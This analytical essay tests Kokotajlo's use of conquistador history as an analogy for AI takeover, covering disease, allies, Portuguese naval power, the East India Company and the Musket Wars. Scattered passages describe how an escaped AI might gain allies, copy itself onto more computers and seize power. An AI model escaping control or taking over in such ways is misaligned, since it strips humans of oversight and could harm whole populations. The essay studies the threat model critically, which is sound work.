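Guns mattered less for the conquistadors than most people assume. Matthew Restall, a historian of colonial Latin America, explains why in a passage reprinted in Far Outliers' *Germs and Steel, Not Guns, Aided Early Conquistadors* (2012). The Spaniards had few cannons and no roads to move them on, and their powder would not fire when damp. A man with a harquebus, the heavy handgun of the time, could expect to fire one shot at most before he had to use it as a club.

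Restall thinks the steel sword was worth more than a horse, a gun and a war dog combined. Aztec soldiers fought with wooden weapons edged with obsidian, a volcanic glass that is very sharp but brittle. Inca soldiers had clubs and copper-tipped axes. A Spaniard with a sword could fight for hours, kill many people and come away with bruises and light cuts. Restall quotes the military historian John Guilmartin, who holds that the Spaniards' other advantages worked because their hand-held weapons were so effective, though no single factor explains Spanish success in combat.

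Others rank the horse higher. In *Heroics of social climbing cowboys* (Times Higher Education, 2004), a review of Restall's book, the art historian Samuel Edgerton agrees about the sword but compares a charging lancer to a tank, against which the native armies had no effective defence. The fighting of 1536 supports him, at least on open ground. Manco's general Quizo Yupanqui destroyed the Spanish relief columns in narrow mountain valleys, where his men could roll boulders onto them. When he attacked Lima, on the flat coast, Spanish cavalry rode down his leading troops and killed him.

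Armour seems to have been less important. In the question session after his talk on the conquistadors, Kokotajlo pointed out that many Spaniards gave up metal armour for the padded cloth the Aztecs wore, because it was more comfortable and almost as good.

Steel and horses let a few hundred Spaniards survive battles that should have killed them all. Their survival gave them time to negotiate, and in 1519 it probably persuaded the Tlaxcalans that they were worth having as allies. But even with better equipment, the Spaniards needed allies to feed them, guard their route to the coast and take a city of 200,000 people. These allies carried the ships, filled in the canals that defenders had cut across the causeways and did most of the fighting. In Restall's account, steel allowed the Spaniards to hold out until native allies could save them.

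The allies could not easily have conquered Tenochtitlan alone either. Tlaxcala had fought the Aztecs for decades without taking the city. At the end of June 1521 the defenders defeated one Spanish assault and captured dozens of Spaniards, whom they sacrificed in sight of the others. Most of the allies then went home for a while. The Spaniards held their camps with cannons, horses and ships until the allies came back, and the siege continued.

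### Did disease do the work?

The most common objection to Kokotajlo's essay, made by Matthew Barnett and others, was that the main cause of the conquests was disease. They argued that people in the Americas had no immunity to Old World diseases, which wrecked both empires, and that the Spaniards merely took over what was left. In Peru, an epidemic caused the civil war. If disease was the main cause, the conquests are weak evidence about small technological leads, and the lesson for AI is to worry about engineered pandemics.

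Kokotajlo replied that smallpox reached Mexico only after Cortés had allied with Tlaxcala, entered the capital and ruled through Moctezuma for months. It also weakened both sides, since it killed Cortés's Tlaxcalan allies too, and disease played no part in Albuquerque's conquests for Portugal. Kokotajlo also argued that if the essay shows a small force can take over a region 10,000 times its size, and disease had removed 90% of the region's strength, the force would still have taken over one 1,000 times its size, which is nearly as alarming.

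Barnett disputed the arithmetic, arguing that a state that loses most of its people also loses its commanders and its harvest. The survivors may be sick or terrified, so the state's strength falls by much more than the death toll suggests. Kokotajlo replied that the first epidemics probably killed closer to half the population than nine-tenths. The Black Death killed between a third and a half of Europeans in the fourteenth century, and he predicted that there were few cases of a small group of outsiders taking over a large region there.

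The European comparison is good evidence that a terrible epidemic alone doesn't let a thousand foreigners take over a kingdom, but it doesn't show that the Spaniards could have succeeded without one. Restall thinks that disease, native disunity and Spanish steel together explain most of the outcome, and that the expeditions would very probably have failed if any one of them had been missing. If he is right, disease was necessary, as Barnett argues, and so was technology, as Kokotajlo argues.

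The reply about timing also works much better for Mexico than for Peru. The worst of the epidemic may have been over by the time Pizarro arrived, but the civil war it had started had only just ended, and Atahualpa's generals were holding Cuzco as a conquered city.

Disease probably mattered most after the victories. In a comment on his essay, Kokotajlo wondered whether it had allowed the Spaniards to betray their allies and dominate Mexico once Tenochtitlan had fallen. This seems very plausible. In August 1521 the native armies around the ruined city outnumbered the Spaniards by about 100 to 1 and could have killed them all. Over the following decades, new epidemics killed most of the native population, while ships kept bringing more Spaniards. Without those deaths, the Spaniards might have won the war in 1521 but remained a minor power in Mexico.

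Kokotajlo accepted part of the objection for a time and added a caveat to the essay, saying that small forces can do this "in times of chaos & disruption, at least". He withdrew the caveat after reading more history. It was probably worth keeping, given what Restall says about disunity and disease, but it may not reassure anyone who worries about AI, since civil wars and other crises are common.

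### How good is the evidence for superior cunning?

Kokotajlo warned at the top of the essay that he was not a historian and had not investigated the cases in detail. In his AI Impacts review, he said he had read only Wikipedia articles before writing the essay. He had since read three books by historians and concluded that it had "held up very well". He had written down predictions before he started reading the books. For example, he was 80% confident that he would end up giving Cortés more than a one-in-ten chance of winning without disease, and he did. Most people test their own theories less carefully, but he was also the judge of whether his predictions had come true.

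His choice of books matters too. He began with the histories of the two conquests that the American William Prescott published in the 1840s. *Exorcising the Ghosts of Prescott from Conquest Historiography* (Dyck, 2024), a review of eight recent books, explains that specialists today define themselves largely against Prescott. Writers in Prescott's tradition made brave and resourceful European men the main actors and gave everyone else secondary roles. They asked how so few Spaniards defeated such large empires, a question Dyck calls misleading. Prescott offers plenty of support for the idea that the conquistadors were unusually cunning, partly because his sources include letters in which Cortés was trying to impress the king of Spain.

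Cortés claimed the alliance with Tlaxcala as his own strategy, and many scholars believed him, according to SuperSummary, a study guide to Restall's book. In Restall's account, the Tlaxcalans chose the alliance because they thought it would bring down their old enemy. If so, some of the diplomacy credited to the Spanish was Tlaxcalan.

The claim about experience has better support than the claim about cunning. Spaniards had successfully taken local rulers hostage in the Caribbean for years before Cortés did it in Mexico, to people who had never seen the tactic. Pizarro then had Cortés's example to copy, and the Incas seem to have heard nothing of what had happened to the Aztecs. The historian Stefan Rinke, whose book Dyck reviews, regards Cortés as a typical member of his class, which fits Kokotajlo's point that so many conquerors from one small region cannot all have been geniuses.

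The Incas did learn from the Spanish. Dyck notes that R. Alan Covey's history of the conquest has examples of them capturing horses and forcing Spanish prisoners to make gunpowder. But most of this came after they had lost their emperor and their capital. In the 1850s Japan was much further behind the Western powers in weapons than the Ottomans or Indians had been behind Albuquerque, but its leaders had already heard in detail how Britain had beaten China. They gave way on trade, bought and copied Western technology, and kept their country independent.

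Kokotajlo grants that no AI would have any practice at taking over the world. An AI would presumably have read every account of every conquest, but its opponents could read the same accounts. He suggests that greater intelligence might substitute for experience. That is possible, but the conquistadors are not evidence for it, since nobody thinks they were more intelligent than the Aztecs.

### A few hundred men, or a hundred thousand?

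By Kokotajlo's own figures, Spaniards made up only about 1% of the army that took Tenochtitlan, and the two sides were roughly equal in size. It is therefore misleading to say that a few hundred men conquered Mexico. Restall argues in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* that many native people saw the war as a civil war in which the Spaniards were important but secondary. He has since criticised his own phrase "native allies", because it was often local leaders who recruited the Spaniards. Rinke prefers to speak of the conquest of Tenochtitlan rather than of Mexico, and treats it as the climax of a larger war among Mesoamericans.

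At Cajamarca, by contrast, 168 men seized the ruler of millions with hardly any help on the day, but they needed a great deal of help to hold the country afterwards.

Cortés got nearly all of his strength from local allies, and by 1521 his side was about as strong as the Aztecs. This could be read as support for Kokotajlo's opponents, who said that a conqueror needs more strength than everyone else combined. But they were talking about strength that an AI would need to have or build for itself, rather than gain from allies. In his talk, Kokotajlo described military takeover as a diplomatic process, in which each victory brings in allies for the next battle and former rivals can change sides with or without a fight.

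If this is how conquest works, a fairly small difference in weapons or reputation could decide whether a force grows or shrinks with each victory. A force that grows by half each time, counting both its losses and its new recruits, is about 130 times its original size after 12 victories. One that shrinks by a tenth each time is down to 28% of its original size. Once a force is growing, the limit is mainly how much there is to conquer. One reader of the talk compared this to an epidemic, which either dies out or spreads through the whole population.

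Restall says that more Spanish expeditions failed than succeeded. His examples include the first attempts on Yucatan, the early campaigns in the mountains of northern Oaxaca, and a journey into the Amazon. When someone asked Kokotajlo about failures, he said that perhaps six to twelve parties had wandered around, found little and starved. There were no other great empires to find, which may also explain why the conquests of Mexico and Peru became famous. Both had rulers whom millions of people already obeyed, and tribute systems that a newcomer could take over largely intact. The Maya of Yucatan and the forests to its south had many small states and no emperor to capture, and the last of those states stayed independent until 1697.

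The role of the allies strengthens the comparison with AI, because an AI would not need its own army if it could offer governments, companies or rebels something they badly wanted, and many rivals today might accept. But it also makes the conquest weaker evidence about technology, since a partner who brings a useful weapon does not normally end up ruling everyone. Tlaxcala had good reason to think it was using the Spaniards, and for some years it benefited from the alliance, receiving privileges that other native cities did not get.

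The Spaniards won largely because they had Spain's backing. Both expeditions received reinforcements, horses and supplies by sea when they needed them, although the king sent no great army and Kokotajlo says the conquests went ahead mostly without support from home. Kokotajlo also concedes that Cortés and Pizarro may have gotten their audiences by claiming to represent a powerful king. An escaped AI would have no home country to help it. It might be able to copy itself instead, if it could get enough computers, and its allies would then face a problem like that of the Tlaxcalans, whose Spanish partners kept growing in number.

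## The view that technology has been given too much credit

J. C. Sharman, a political scientist at Cambridge, thinks that European expansion depended on local people almost everywhere before the nineteenth century. Cortés, for example, had roughly a hundred native allies for every Spaniard. Sharman's article *Myths of military revolution* (2018) and book *Empires of the Weak* (2019) both make this argument and attack the military revolution thesis, which attributes the early conquests to gunpowder warfare. He doubts that Europeans had much of a technological lead over their rivals on land before the industrial age.

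### What Sharman denies and what he grants

The forces that Europeans sent overseas were tiny compared with the armies that fought in Europe. Many were private businesses, and few used the volley fire that Parker describes. Kinkel (2019), in a review of *Empires of the Weak*, points out that European states sent large professional armies against a non-European enemy only in North Africa and Eastern Europe, where they lost more often than they won. If Europeans had won their empires through the new military methods, they should have done best where they used all of them. The comparison isn't quite fair, since the Ottomans were also among the strongest opponents, but it weakens the case that Europeans conquered the world through drill and volley fire.

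Europeans were also not the only people who could send forces a long way. In *Gunboat Diplomacy*, a draft paper on naval force and trade, Sharman notes that Ming China sent fleets with up to 26,000 men as far as East Africa between 1405 and 1433. In the 1590s Japan moved well over 100,000 soldiers to Korea, more than any European power could send abroad until the nineteenth century.

Sharman argues that Europeans expanded by finding local allies and deferring to the states they could not beat. Hare, in a review of *Empires of the Weak*, quotes him calling expansion "as much a story of European deference and subordination as one of domination". The English East India Company, for example, was a trading company with its own soldiers and ships. In 1686 it went to war with the Mughal Empire, which then ruled most of India, and lost. Its envoys had to prostrate themselves before the emperor Aurangzeb,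 and the Company paid a fine to get its trade back.

Sharman makes one large exception for the open sea. European ships carried cannons heavy enough to sink other ships, had hulls sturdy enough to withstand their opponents' lighter guns, and could sail closer to the wind, which let their captains choose when to fight. But he thinks Europeans won control of Asian waters largely by default, because most of the great Asian rulers drew their revenue from land, saw little reason to build ocean-going navies and left merchants to look after themselves. He cites a ruler of Gujarat, in western India, who held that wars at sea were the business of merchants and did not affect the prestige of kings.

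### Albuquerque's ports

The Portuguese, who reached India by sea in 1498, are a good test of this argument because disease gave them no advantage in Asia and many of their opponents had guns. Afonso de Albuquerque, who governed the Portuguese there from 1509 to 1515, is Kokotajlo's third example of a conqueror with a small force. He planned to take the ports that controlled the main trade routes.

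In 1502, 18 Portuguese vessels met about 90 Indian ones off the Malabar coast of southwest India. *Arms and the Asian* (Subrahmanyam and Parker, 2008) describes how the Portuguese sailed through them in a line, fired their heavy guns at the waterline, then turned round and did it again. They had measured their powder into bags beforehand so they could reload quickly. The Indian ships fired many guns, but all were small and did no structural damage. Several Indian ships sank and the survivors fled.

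Goa belonged to the Sultanate of Bijapur. Albuquerque took it early in 1510 with the help of a local sea captain, Timoji, who had suggested the attack. Albuquerque lost it within a few months when a Bijapuri army arrived, then took it again in November. Both sides used artillery, and the Portuguese found many guns in the town afterwards.

In 1511 he sailed on to Malacca, on the strait between the Indian Ocean and the South China Sea. The city had more than 100,000 people but no regular fortifications, and it was short of gunners and powder. A naval bombardment failed to capture it. Then 1,500 Portuguese and 800 Chinese and Indian allies landed and stormed the stockade. Hoffman writes that the defenders outnumbered the Portuguese by nearly twenty to one, and that the landing party turned back war elephants with pikes. The victors built a timber fort within a month, and later a fort of stones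 taken from mosques and houses. Portugal held the city until the Dutch took it in 1641.

Hormuz is an island at the mouth of the Persian Gulf. Albuquerque defeated the ships in its harbour in 1507 and demanded tribute, but some of his captains deserted him before he could finish a fort. He returned in 1515, completed the fort and left the local king on the throne.

Albuquerque's great failure was at Aden, near the entrance to the Red Sea. In 1513 his men tried to climb its walls, but their ladders broke under the weight. In *Reassessing Portuguese military superiority in Asia in the sixteenth century*, De Jesus (2021) takes the defeat as a sign of how much weaker the Portuguese were when their ships could not help, and adds that the commanders lost control of the attack. Without Aden, the Portuguese never closed the Red Sea route to rival spice merchants.

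With these ports and their warships, the Portuguese required every ship in the Indian Ocean to buy a pass from them, and they plundered, seized or sank ships without one. Sharman treats this as a protection racket, since a pass mainly protected merchants from the Portuguese themselves. The Portuguese had too few ships to enforce the requirement everywhere, but by 1518 their king received more revenue from spices than from Portugal itself.

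### Why control stopped near the coast

Ships can carry heavy guns wherever the water is deep, but on land people have to drag them, and the Portuguese had few people to do it. Around 1580 there were only about 16,000 Portuguese and Portuguese speakers of mixed descent in all of Asia.

An encounter in 1547 shows that the Portuguese lost their superiority when they left their ships. João de Castro, a later governor, landed near Broach in Gujarat with about 1,800 men. The sultan of Gujarat had about 5,000 men, including cavalry, as well as field guns and war elephants. The Gujaratis retreated and Castro's men followed, until he realised that the sultan was drawing them away from their boats. He went back to the river, the Gujaratis chose not to follow him there, and nobody fought. As de Jesus says, both commanders knew that the Portuguese advantage depended on staying near the ships.

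European ships were also vulnerable in shallow water. At Chaul in 1508, an Egyptian and Gujarati fleet of mostly galleys and smaller vessels beat a Portuguese squadron that was running out of gunpowder. European navies remained weak on rivers and along coasts until they had steamboats.

De Jesus corrects Sharman on one point, which is that Europeans did sometimes use their newest methods overseas, and the methods worked. In 1512 Bijapuri troops held a fort near Goa that Albuquerque could not break with his naval guns. He then advanced with trained blocks of pikemen and men with early muskets, a system that Portuguese veterans had brought back from the wars in Italy, and the garrison gave up the fort. But de Jesus found only occasional cases like this, and he agrees with Sharman that the Portuguese succeeded mainly by seizing and defending strong points on the coast of a politically divided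 region.

The Portuguese had a real lead at sea and used it constantly, and it gave them a lasting chain of ports and a toll on shipping. Albuquerque arguably took control of the sea, but not of any large territory on land. It is hard to judge how much the lead helped against a strong opponent, because the biggest states seldom contested it. When a Chinese fleet did fight the Portuguese in 1522, it beat them badly.

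### Plassey and the taxes of Bengal

Sharman complains that historians string together victories from Cortés to Plassey in 1757 to produce "a false story of four centuries of Western dominance", a passage Peter Gordon quotes in the Asian Review of Books. He is right that Albuquerque's capture of ports did not lead naturally to Plassey. But after Plassey, Europeans conquered an Indian interior with tens of millions of people, something the Portuguese never attempted.

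By then the Mughal Empire had broken up. Bengal, its richest province, was independent in practice under a ruler called the nawab. In June 1756 the nawab Siraj ud-Daulah captured Calcutta, the East India Company's main town in Bengal. Robert Clive, a Company officer, retook it in January 1757 with the help of a Royal Navy squadron, and in March the squadron's guns helped him capture the French settlement up the river. Meanwhile a group of bankers and courtiers in Bengal wanted to get rid of Siraj and chose one of his senior commanders, Mir Jafar, to replace him.

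The bribe that the Company is often said to have given Mir Jafar was the throne, and most of the money came from him. He promised the Company 10 million rupees, worth more than £1 million, and further sums to its officers, its troops and the residents of Calcutta. Clive took £234,000 for himself.

The armies met at Plassey on 23 June. Clive had about 3,000 men, of whom more than 2,000 were Indian soldiers, or sepoys, and about ten light guns. The nawab had around 50,000 men and 53 mostly heavy cannons. His army outnumbered Clive's by about 17 to 1, but Mir Jafar and his fellow conspirators commanded most of it and kept their troops out of the fight. Perhaps 12,000 men opposed Clive, a ratio of 4 to 1.

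At midday a storm soaked the nawab's gunpowder, but the Company's gunners had covered theirs. Mir Madan, one of the few loyal generals, attacked, apparently thinking the Company's powder was wet too, and its guns killed him. Siraj fled, and the rest of his army soon followed. Clive lost about 20 men and the nawab about 500. Within days Mir Jafar became nawab, and his son had Siraj killed.

Plassey is therefore poor evidence about weapons. The battle of Buxar, in October 1764, is better evidence because most of the Company's opponents fought. About 7,000 Company troops, most of them sepoys, beat some 40,000 men under the Mughal emperor, a later nawab of Bengal and the ruler of neighbouring Awadh. The Company had more than 800 killed and wounded.

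In August 1765 the emperor granted the Company the *diwani*, the right to collect the taxes of Bengal and two neighbouring provinces, in return for 2.6 million rupees a year. Perhaps 20 million people lived there. Clive expected about £1.65 million a year to be left after all costs. The Company was formally a tax collector for the Mughal emperor, which is the sort of deference Sharman describes, but it now had the income of a large state and spent much of it on soldiers. Its army grew from about 18,000 men in 1763 to more than 150,000 in 1805, most of them Indian.

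### Indian armies with European weapons

The Company's later opponents were often as well armed as it was. Haidar Ali and his son Tipu Sultan, who ruled Mysore in southern India, had modern muskets, good cannons and French advisers. They also had iron-cased rockets better than any in Europe, and the British later copied them. In 1769 Haidar Ali rode almost to the walls of Madras and forced the Company to make peace. In 1780 he and Tipu killed or captured nearly all of a Company column of about 3,800 men at Pollilur.

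The Marathas, a group of allied states that dominated western and central India, went further. One of their leaders, Mahadji Scindia, hired Benoît de Boigne, an officer from Savoy, to train infantry in the European manner, and his foundries cast cannons. His successor's army met Arthur Wellesley, the future Duke of Wellington, at Assaye in September 1803. Wellesley had about 4,500 men. The Marathas had more than 10,000 trained infantry, a much larger number of irregular troops and about 100 guns. Wellesley won and captured most of the Maratha guns, which he thought were as good as his own. But nearly 1,600 of his men, more than one in three, were killed, wounded or missing. At Omdurman, where the gap in weapons was enormous, Kitchener's army lost fewer than one in fifty.

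If the weapons were about equal, the Company kept winning in large part because it had more money. Yazdani (2021), also reviewing *Empires of the Weak*, writes that the taxes of Bengal gave the Company more revenue than any other power in India, and that wealthy Indian bankers lent it plenty more. It could pay its soldiers fairly regularly and raise another army after a defeat like Pollilur. Scindia's successor often owed his troops months of wages. When war began in 1803, the Company offered to provide for European officers who left his service. Many did, and his French commander-in-chief, Perron, surrendered before the Battle of Assaye.

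Money also helped buy allies. The Marathas and the ruler of Hyderabad both joined the Company against Tipu in 1790, and two years later he had to give up half his territory and 33 million rupees. In 1799 the Company and Hyderabad attacked again, stormed his capital and killed him. Yazdani adds that naval power mattered even in these wars. Tipu had tried and failed to build an ocean-going fleet, so the Company could move troops and supplies freely along the coast.

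Sharman's more surprising claim is that states that copied Western armies often made themselves easier to conquer. Maratha history gives this claim some support. In 1779 the Marathas burned crops and cut off supplies in front of a Company army advancing on Poona, and forced it to surrender. In 1804 the cavalry of another Maratha leader, Holkar, chased a Company force for hundreds of miles and took its guns. Scindia's infantry and heavy artillery could not avoid battle in this way, so Wellesley could attack them. But Mysore's trained troops did very well at Pollilur, and cavalry raids could hardly have taken Bengal's taxes away from the Company. The worst choice was probably to copy the Western regiments without the steady pay that supported them.

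### The case for ships, forts and better guns

Hoffman's main reply, about the allies, is a good one. Divisions like those in Mexico or India existed everywhere, including in Europe, so anyone could have exploited them. But people join a small band of foreigners only if they expect it to win, and in his view only better technology could have made so few Europeans look like winners. If so, the allies are evidence that the weapons were powerful. De Jesus thinks the apparent superiority of Portuguese ships helped persuade Cochin and other Indian ports to ally with Portugal. The plotters who sided with Clive in 1757 had just seen him and the navy beat both the nawab and the French.

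Fortresses are the other main evidence on this side. Subrahmanyam and Parker argue that the artillery fortress was the one European advantage that worked everywhere. Steel and ships allowed Spain and Portugal to capture places, but forts allowed small garrisons to keep them. In 1568 the Portuguese at Malacca held out against a force ten times their size. At Diu in 1546 a garrison survived a siege of almost eight months by a well-equipped Gujarati army because Portuguese ships could still bring in supplies.

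Asian armies did take some of these forts. The Chinese commander Koxinga captured the main Dutch fort on Taiwan in 1662 after about nine months, and the Omanis took the Portuguese fort at Mombasa in 1698 after almost three years. The length of these sieges suggests that the forts were good but depended on help arriving by sea. *Spain and the Military Revolution* reports the same dependence in North Africa, where Spanish garrisons relied on supplies from Spain and never really broke out of their enclaves. Andrade, a historian of Chinese warfare, considers Parker's argument about drill, warships and fortresses "about half right" for East Asia.

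Hoffman also has evidence that does not depend on who won. From the sixteenth century on, Europeans exported guns to the rest of the world, and Asian rulers hired European experts to make and use them. In the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, handguns were cheaper in Europe than in Asia relative to other goods. This suggests that Europe had a lead in making weapons. It doesn't show how much the lead helped in battle, and selling the guns presumably reduced that advantage.

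Sharman's argument is weakest for the period after 1750. Yazdani welcomes his attack on older histories but thinks he goes too far, with an "almost complete denial of structural European advantages" such as central banks, national debts and joint-stock companies, which raise money by selling shares. William Dalrymple's *The Anarchy* dates the East India Company's replacement of the Mughals to between 1756 and 1803. Steam gunboats and breech-loading rifles came decades later, so industrial weapons cannot explain that change, or how Austria and its allies drove the Ottomans out of most of Hungary between 1683 and 1699.

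Sharman could answer that the Company conquered India with Indian soldiers, Indian taxes and Indian loans. He could add that it did not always control what it had conquered, a point by the historian Jon Wilson cited in Reviews in History. This is fair, but the Company still had to organise the soldiers, taxes and loans, and Indian states that could draw on the same people did not do it as well for as long.

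### What would decide between them

Hoffman and Sharman disagree partly over what counts as technology. Hoffman counts training, supply, discipline and administration as gunpowder technology, along with swords and pikes. Sharman mostly means new weapons and the tactics that went with them. Assaye supports Hoffman if technology includes a well-run army, but Sharman if it means only better guns. The difference matters in practice because a rival can buy muskets in a year but may need decades to build a tax system that can pay its soldiers.

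One useful way to test the remaining disagreement would be to compare European conquerors with others. Babur, the founder of the Mughal Empire, took Delhi in 1526 with perhaps 12,000 men, and the Manchus conquered all of China in the seventeenth century. Babur did use guns, although Subrahmanyam and Parker give much of the credit to his archers and cavalry. If Asian armies without a technological lead over their opponents conquered as much land per soldier as Europeans did, the European lead was probably worth little. A fair comparison should include failed expeditions and separate places that ships could reach from places they could not. Hoffman should expect Europeans to do clearly better than others in both kinds of place, while Sharman should expect an advantage only near deep water.

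The timing of alliances would also help test Hoffman's claim that technology attracted the allies. He is right if local rulers usually joined Europeans after seeing their weapons win, but not if they joined beforehand or offered the same terms to any band of mercenaries. Mexico and Bengal both seem to fit his claim, since Tlaxcala fought Cortés before joining him and the plotters had seen Clive fight before they dealt with him. But those are two famous successes, and someone would need to check the alliances that failed.

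On the evidence so far, Sharman is mostly right about land warfare in Asia before about 1750, and wrong if he means that the naval lead hardly mattered. India between 1757 and 1803 is harder to judge. The ideal test would be a war between the Company and an Indian state with equal weapons, revenue and access to credit. No such state existed after 1765, because the Company was collecting the taxes of Bengal.

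## The view that leads erode because technology spreads

The Marathas had cannons as good as Wellesley's in 1803 partly because Indian rulers had been hiring European gunfounders and officers for generations. People who think technological leads erode see this as typical, because rivals try to buy, copy or steal weapons that win battles. On this view Mexico and Peru were unusual, because the decisive fighting was over before the losers could get many horses or much steel.

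Scholars of international relations have generally assumed that technological leads erode as technology spreads. The political scientists Andrea and Mauro Gilli (2019), in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, quote Kenneth Waltz's observation that the weapons of the major powers come to look much the same. They also discuss the economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron's "advantage of backwardness". A country that copies saves the cost of the original research, avoids projects that turn out to be impossible, and can spend the savings on a better design. The Gillis accept that this was true of weapons in 1900 but think it is much less true today.

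### How rivals catch up

The fastest way to catch up is to buy the weapon. This works best when several countries sell it, because a buyer refused by one can turn to another. Capturing a weapon is cheap but provides only a sample. For example, China obtained an American F-117 stealth aircraft that crashed in Serbia in 1999 and could study it, but still had to learn how to make one. Hired experts can teach skills that nobody has written down, as Russian engineers did when they trained Chinese workers to assemble Su-27 fighters.

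Copying takes longest, because the copier needs factories and skilled workers. Japan's navy combined several of these methods. In 1905 most of its warships were British-made. It bought foreign ships, tested them exhaustively and then built improved versions. By the 1920s Japanese shipyards could match any in the world.

A rival can also develop countermeasures, which may not require having the weapon itself. Gilli and Gilli point out that countermeasures only cancel an advantage. Good anti-aircraft missiles protect a country's own sky, but they don't give it an air force that can fight far from home. That limit matters a great deal to a state that wants to be a world power, but a state that only wants to avoid being conquered may not need to catch up.

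### What adopting a weapon takes

Some weapons spread within a few years, while others stay in a few hands for generations. In *The Diffusion of Military Power*, the political scientist Michael Horowitz (2010) explains that an adopter needs both enough money to buy or build the technology and an organisation that can change how it recruits, trains and fights. A state that lacks the money will look for a substitute, such as an alliance with a state that has the weapon. Few states will adopt an innovation that requires difficult reorganisation, even if it is cheap.

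Horowitz tests this on aircraft carriers, nuclear weapons, battlefleets and suicide terrorism. Carriers are extremely expensive, and a navy needs years of practice to launch and land aircraft on one safely, so very few navies operate large ones. A suicide bombing costs almost nothing, but a group has to recruit and train people in a new way. Some older groups with settled methods, such as the Provisional IRA, never adopted the tactic.

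If the theory is right, a lead will be short when rivals can buy the weapon and give it to their existing soldiers, and longer when they have to rebuild their army first. The leader is also at some risk from the next innovation, since an organisation that is very good at the current way of fighting may find it hard to change.

Flexibility is difficult to measure, though. Horowitz uses the age of a terrorist group, on the assumption that older groups are more rigid. In an exchange on the scholarly forum H-Diplo/ISSF, the Gillis object that this does not fit the management research his theory builds on, and that a group's size would be a better measure. Researchers should choose the measure before looking at which groups adopted an innovation. Otherwise they can call any group that failed to adopt it rigid, and no evidence could count against the theory.

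### The Musket Wars

New Zealand in the early nineteenth century is an unusually clear case of a technological lead appearing and vanishing. Māori tribes had similar stone and wooden weapons and fought in similar ways, so a tribe that got guns early had few other advantages over its neighbours. European diseases did most of their damage later. In these respects, New Zealand is a better test of technology's effects than Mexico or Peru.

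The first result was a defeat for the side with guns, at Moremonui in 1807 or 1808. According to Basil Keane's *Musket wars*, an entry in Te Ara, New Zealand's online encyclopedia, Ngāpuhi, a tribe from the far north, had some muskets, but Ngāti Whātua ambushed and beat them with only traditional weapons. Ngāti Whātua took advantage of the time it took to reload, according to NZHistory's *Hongi Hika*. A fit man could run a musket's short effective range before its owner had reloaded, so each gun was likely to fire only once before the fighting became hand to hand.

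Hongi Hika, a Ngāpuhi chief, lost two brothers in the battle and survived by hiding in a swamp. By 1815 he was convinced that muskets would work if he had enough of them. Even in 1820 one musket cost 200 baskets of potatoes or up to 15 pigs, and traders often sold Māori old, poor-quality guns. But by about 1818 Ngāpuhi had enough muskets for a successful raid on the Bay of Plenty, far to the south-east.

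In 1820 Hongi travelled to England, where he met King George IV and received a suit of armour and other gifts. According to the library biography *Hongi Hika*, he stopped in Sydney on the way home and traded gifts from the trip for muskets, powder and swords. He acquired 300 muskets in 1821, according to NZHistory.

He also used muskets differently. *The Musket Wars*, a programme from New Zealand's public broadcaster, RNZ, credits him with introducing massed volleys. If 300 men fire in three groups, and each group needs 24 seconds to reload, 100 muskets can fire every eight seconds. A charge that would have overwhelmed a few dozen gunmen then faces several volleys. This is probably why muskets achieved so little at Moremonui and so much after 1821, although the guns had hardly changed.

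Hongi attacked Ngāti Pāoa at Mauinaina, in what is now Auckland, that year. In 1822 he heavily defeated Ngāti Maru at Thames and the Waikato tribes at Mātakitaki. He beat Te Arawa on an island in Lake Rotorua in 1823, and in 1825 he defeated Ngāti Whātua, who had won at Moremonui. Ngāpuhi suffered heavy losses in these victories, but their opponents could not hold out even in fortified villages (*pā*).

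Potatoes, another European import, helped make such long campaigns possible. Custom required men to grow kūmara, the traditional sweet potato, so they could usually fight only in summer. Women and slaves could grow potatoes, which also yielded more food per hectare. A war party could carry the surplus as food, or its tribe could trade it for muskets. Successful raids brought in captives whose labour could pay for more guns, so for a few years Ngāpuhi's lead could partly sustain itself.

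When two sections of Ngāpuhi fought each other in 1819, they agreed in effect to use traditional weapons instead of their muskets, because they were close relatives and wanted to avoid many deaths.

Their rivals bought muskets as fast as they could. Steve Watters's *Musket wars*, a feature for the NZHistory website, lists other ways tribes tried to avoid fighting, including diplomacy, gifts and arranged marriages. But if these failed, a tribe without guns was in great danger. Keane describes how tribes had to concentrate on producing goods to pay for hundreds of muskets. Once a tribe had enough, it could stop buying and its economy could return to normal. Prices also fell over time.

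Defenders rebuilt their *pā* too. A new light outer fence slowed attackers close to the defenders, who fired through a second fence from a trench behind it. Some later builders shaped the defences so that men could fire along the wall at anyone who reached it, and hung bundles of green flax to deaden the enemy's shot. Engineers in Italy had found similar answers to gunpowder three centuries earlier.

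Ngāpuhi lost their lead within about a decade. Waikato and Hauraki fighters defeated a Ngāpuhi war party in 1828, and Ngāti Hauā and Ngāi Te Rangi defeated another in 1831. In 1832 Waikato drove off a Ngāpuhi invasion. The spread of guns may not be the only reason, because Hongi died in 1828 and nobody after him could raise such large armies. But his successors were also attacking people who now had guns and knew how to use them.

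Keane estimates that by then around 20,000 Māori had died from direct and indirect causes, out of a population that historians often put at roughly 100,000. Thousands more had become slaves or refugees. Some of these deaths would have happened without muskets, since the tribes had fought before, but earlier wars were seasonal and mostly local.

Some of the lasting gains went to tribes other than Ngāpuhi. Waikato expelled Ngāti Toa from their home on the west coast in 1821. Ngāti Toa's chief, Te Rauparaha, took them south to the Kāpiti coast, where they could trade with Europeans. From there, he and his allies conquered much of the South Island, though Ngāi Tahu, the main tribe there, resisted much more strongly once they had muskets too. So while Ngāpuhi's lead was disappearing in the north, the tribes that had caught up could still use their guns against people further from the traders.

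The worst case was the Chatham Islands, about 800 kilometres east of New Zealand. In 1835 two allies of Ngāti Toa, Ngāti Mutunga and Ngāti Tama, arrived there on a European ship. Muskets had by then spread across most of New Zealand, but the Moriori who lived on the islands had no guns, and they had a long-standing law against killing. The invaders killed about 300 of some 1,700 Moriori and enslaved the rest.

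The colonial government then made many of the results permanent. Its Native Land Court ruled that tribal boundaries should be those of 1840, when the Treaty of Waitangi was signed and most of the fighting had just ended. A tribe that had lost its land in the 1820s had no claim in that court, even if it had as many muskets as its conqueror by 1840. A musket lead of about ten years helped decide who owned land for generations.

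### Ethiopia's rifles and Japan's army

Ethiopia and Japan both kept European powers out in the nineteenth century, Ethiopia mainly by buying weapons and Japan by rebuilding much of its state.

Menelik II became emperor of Ethiopia in 1889. According to the textbook *Ways of the World with Sources*, he used the Europeans' rivalry in north-east Africa to buy arms from Russia, France, Germany, Britain and Italy. He also gave up some territory in the north to get a treaty with Italy. Italy later claimed that the treaty had made Ethiopia its protectorate. Menelik rejected the claim and prepared for war.

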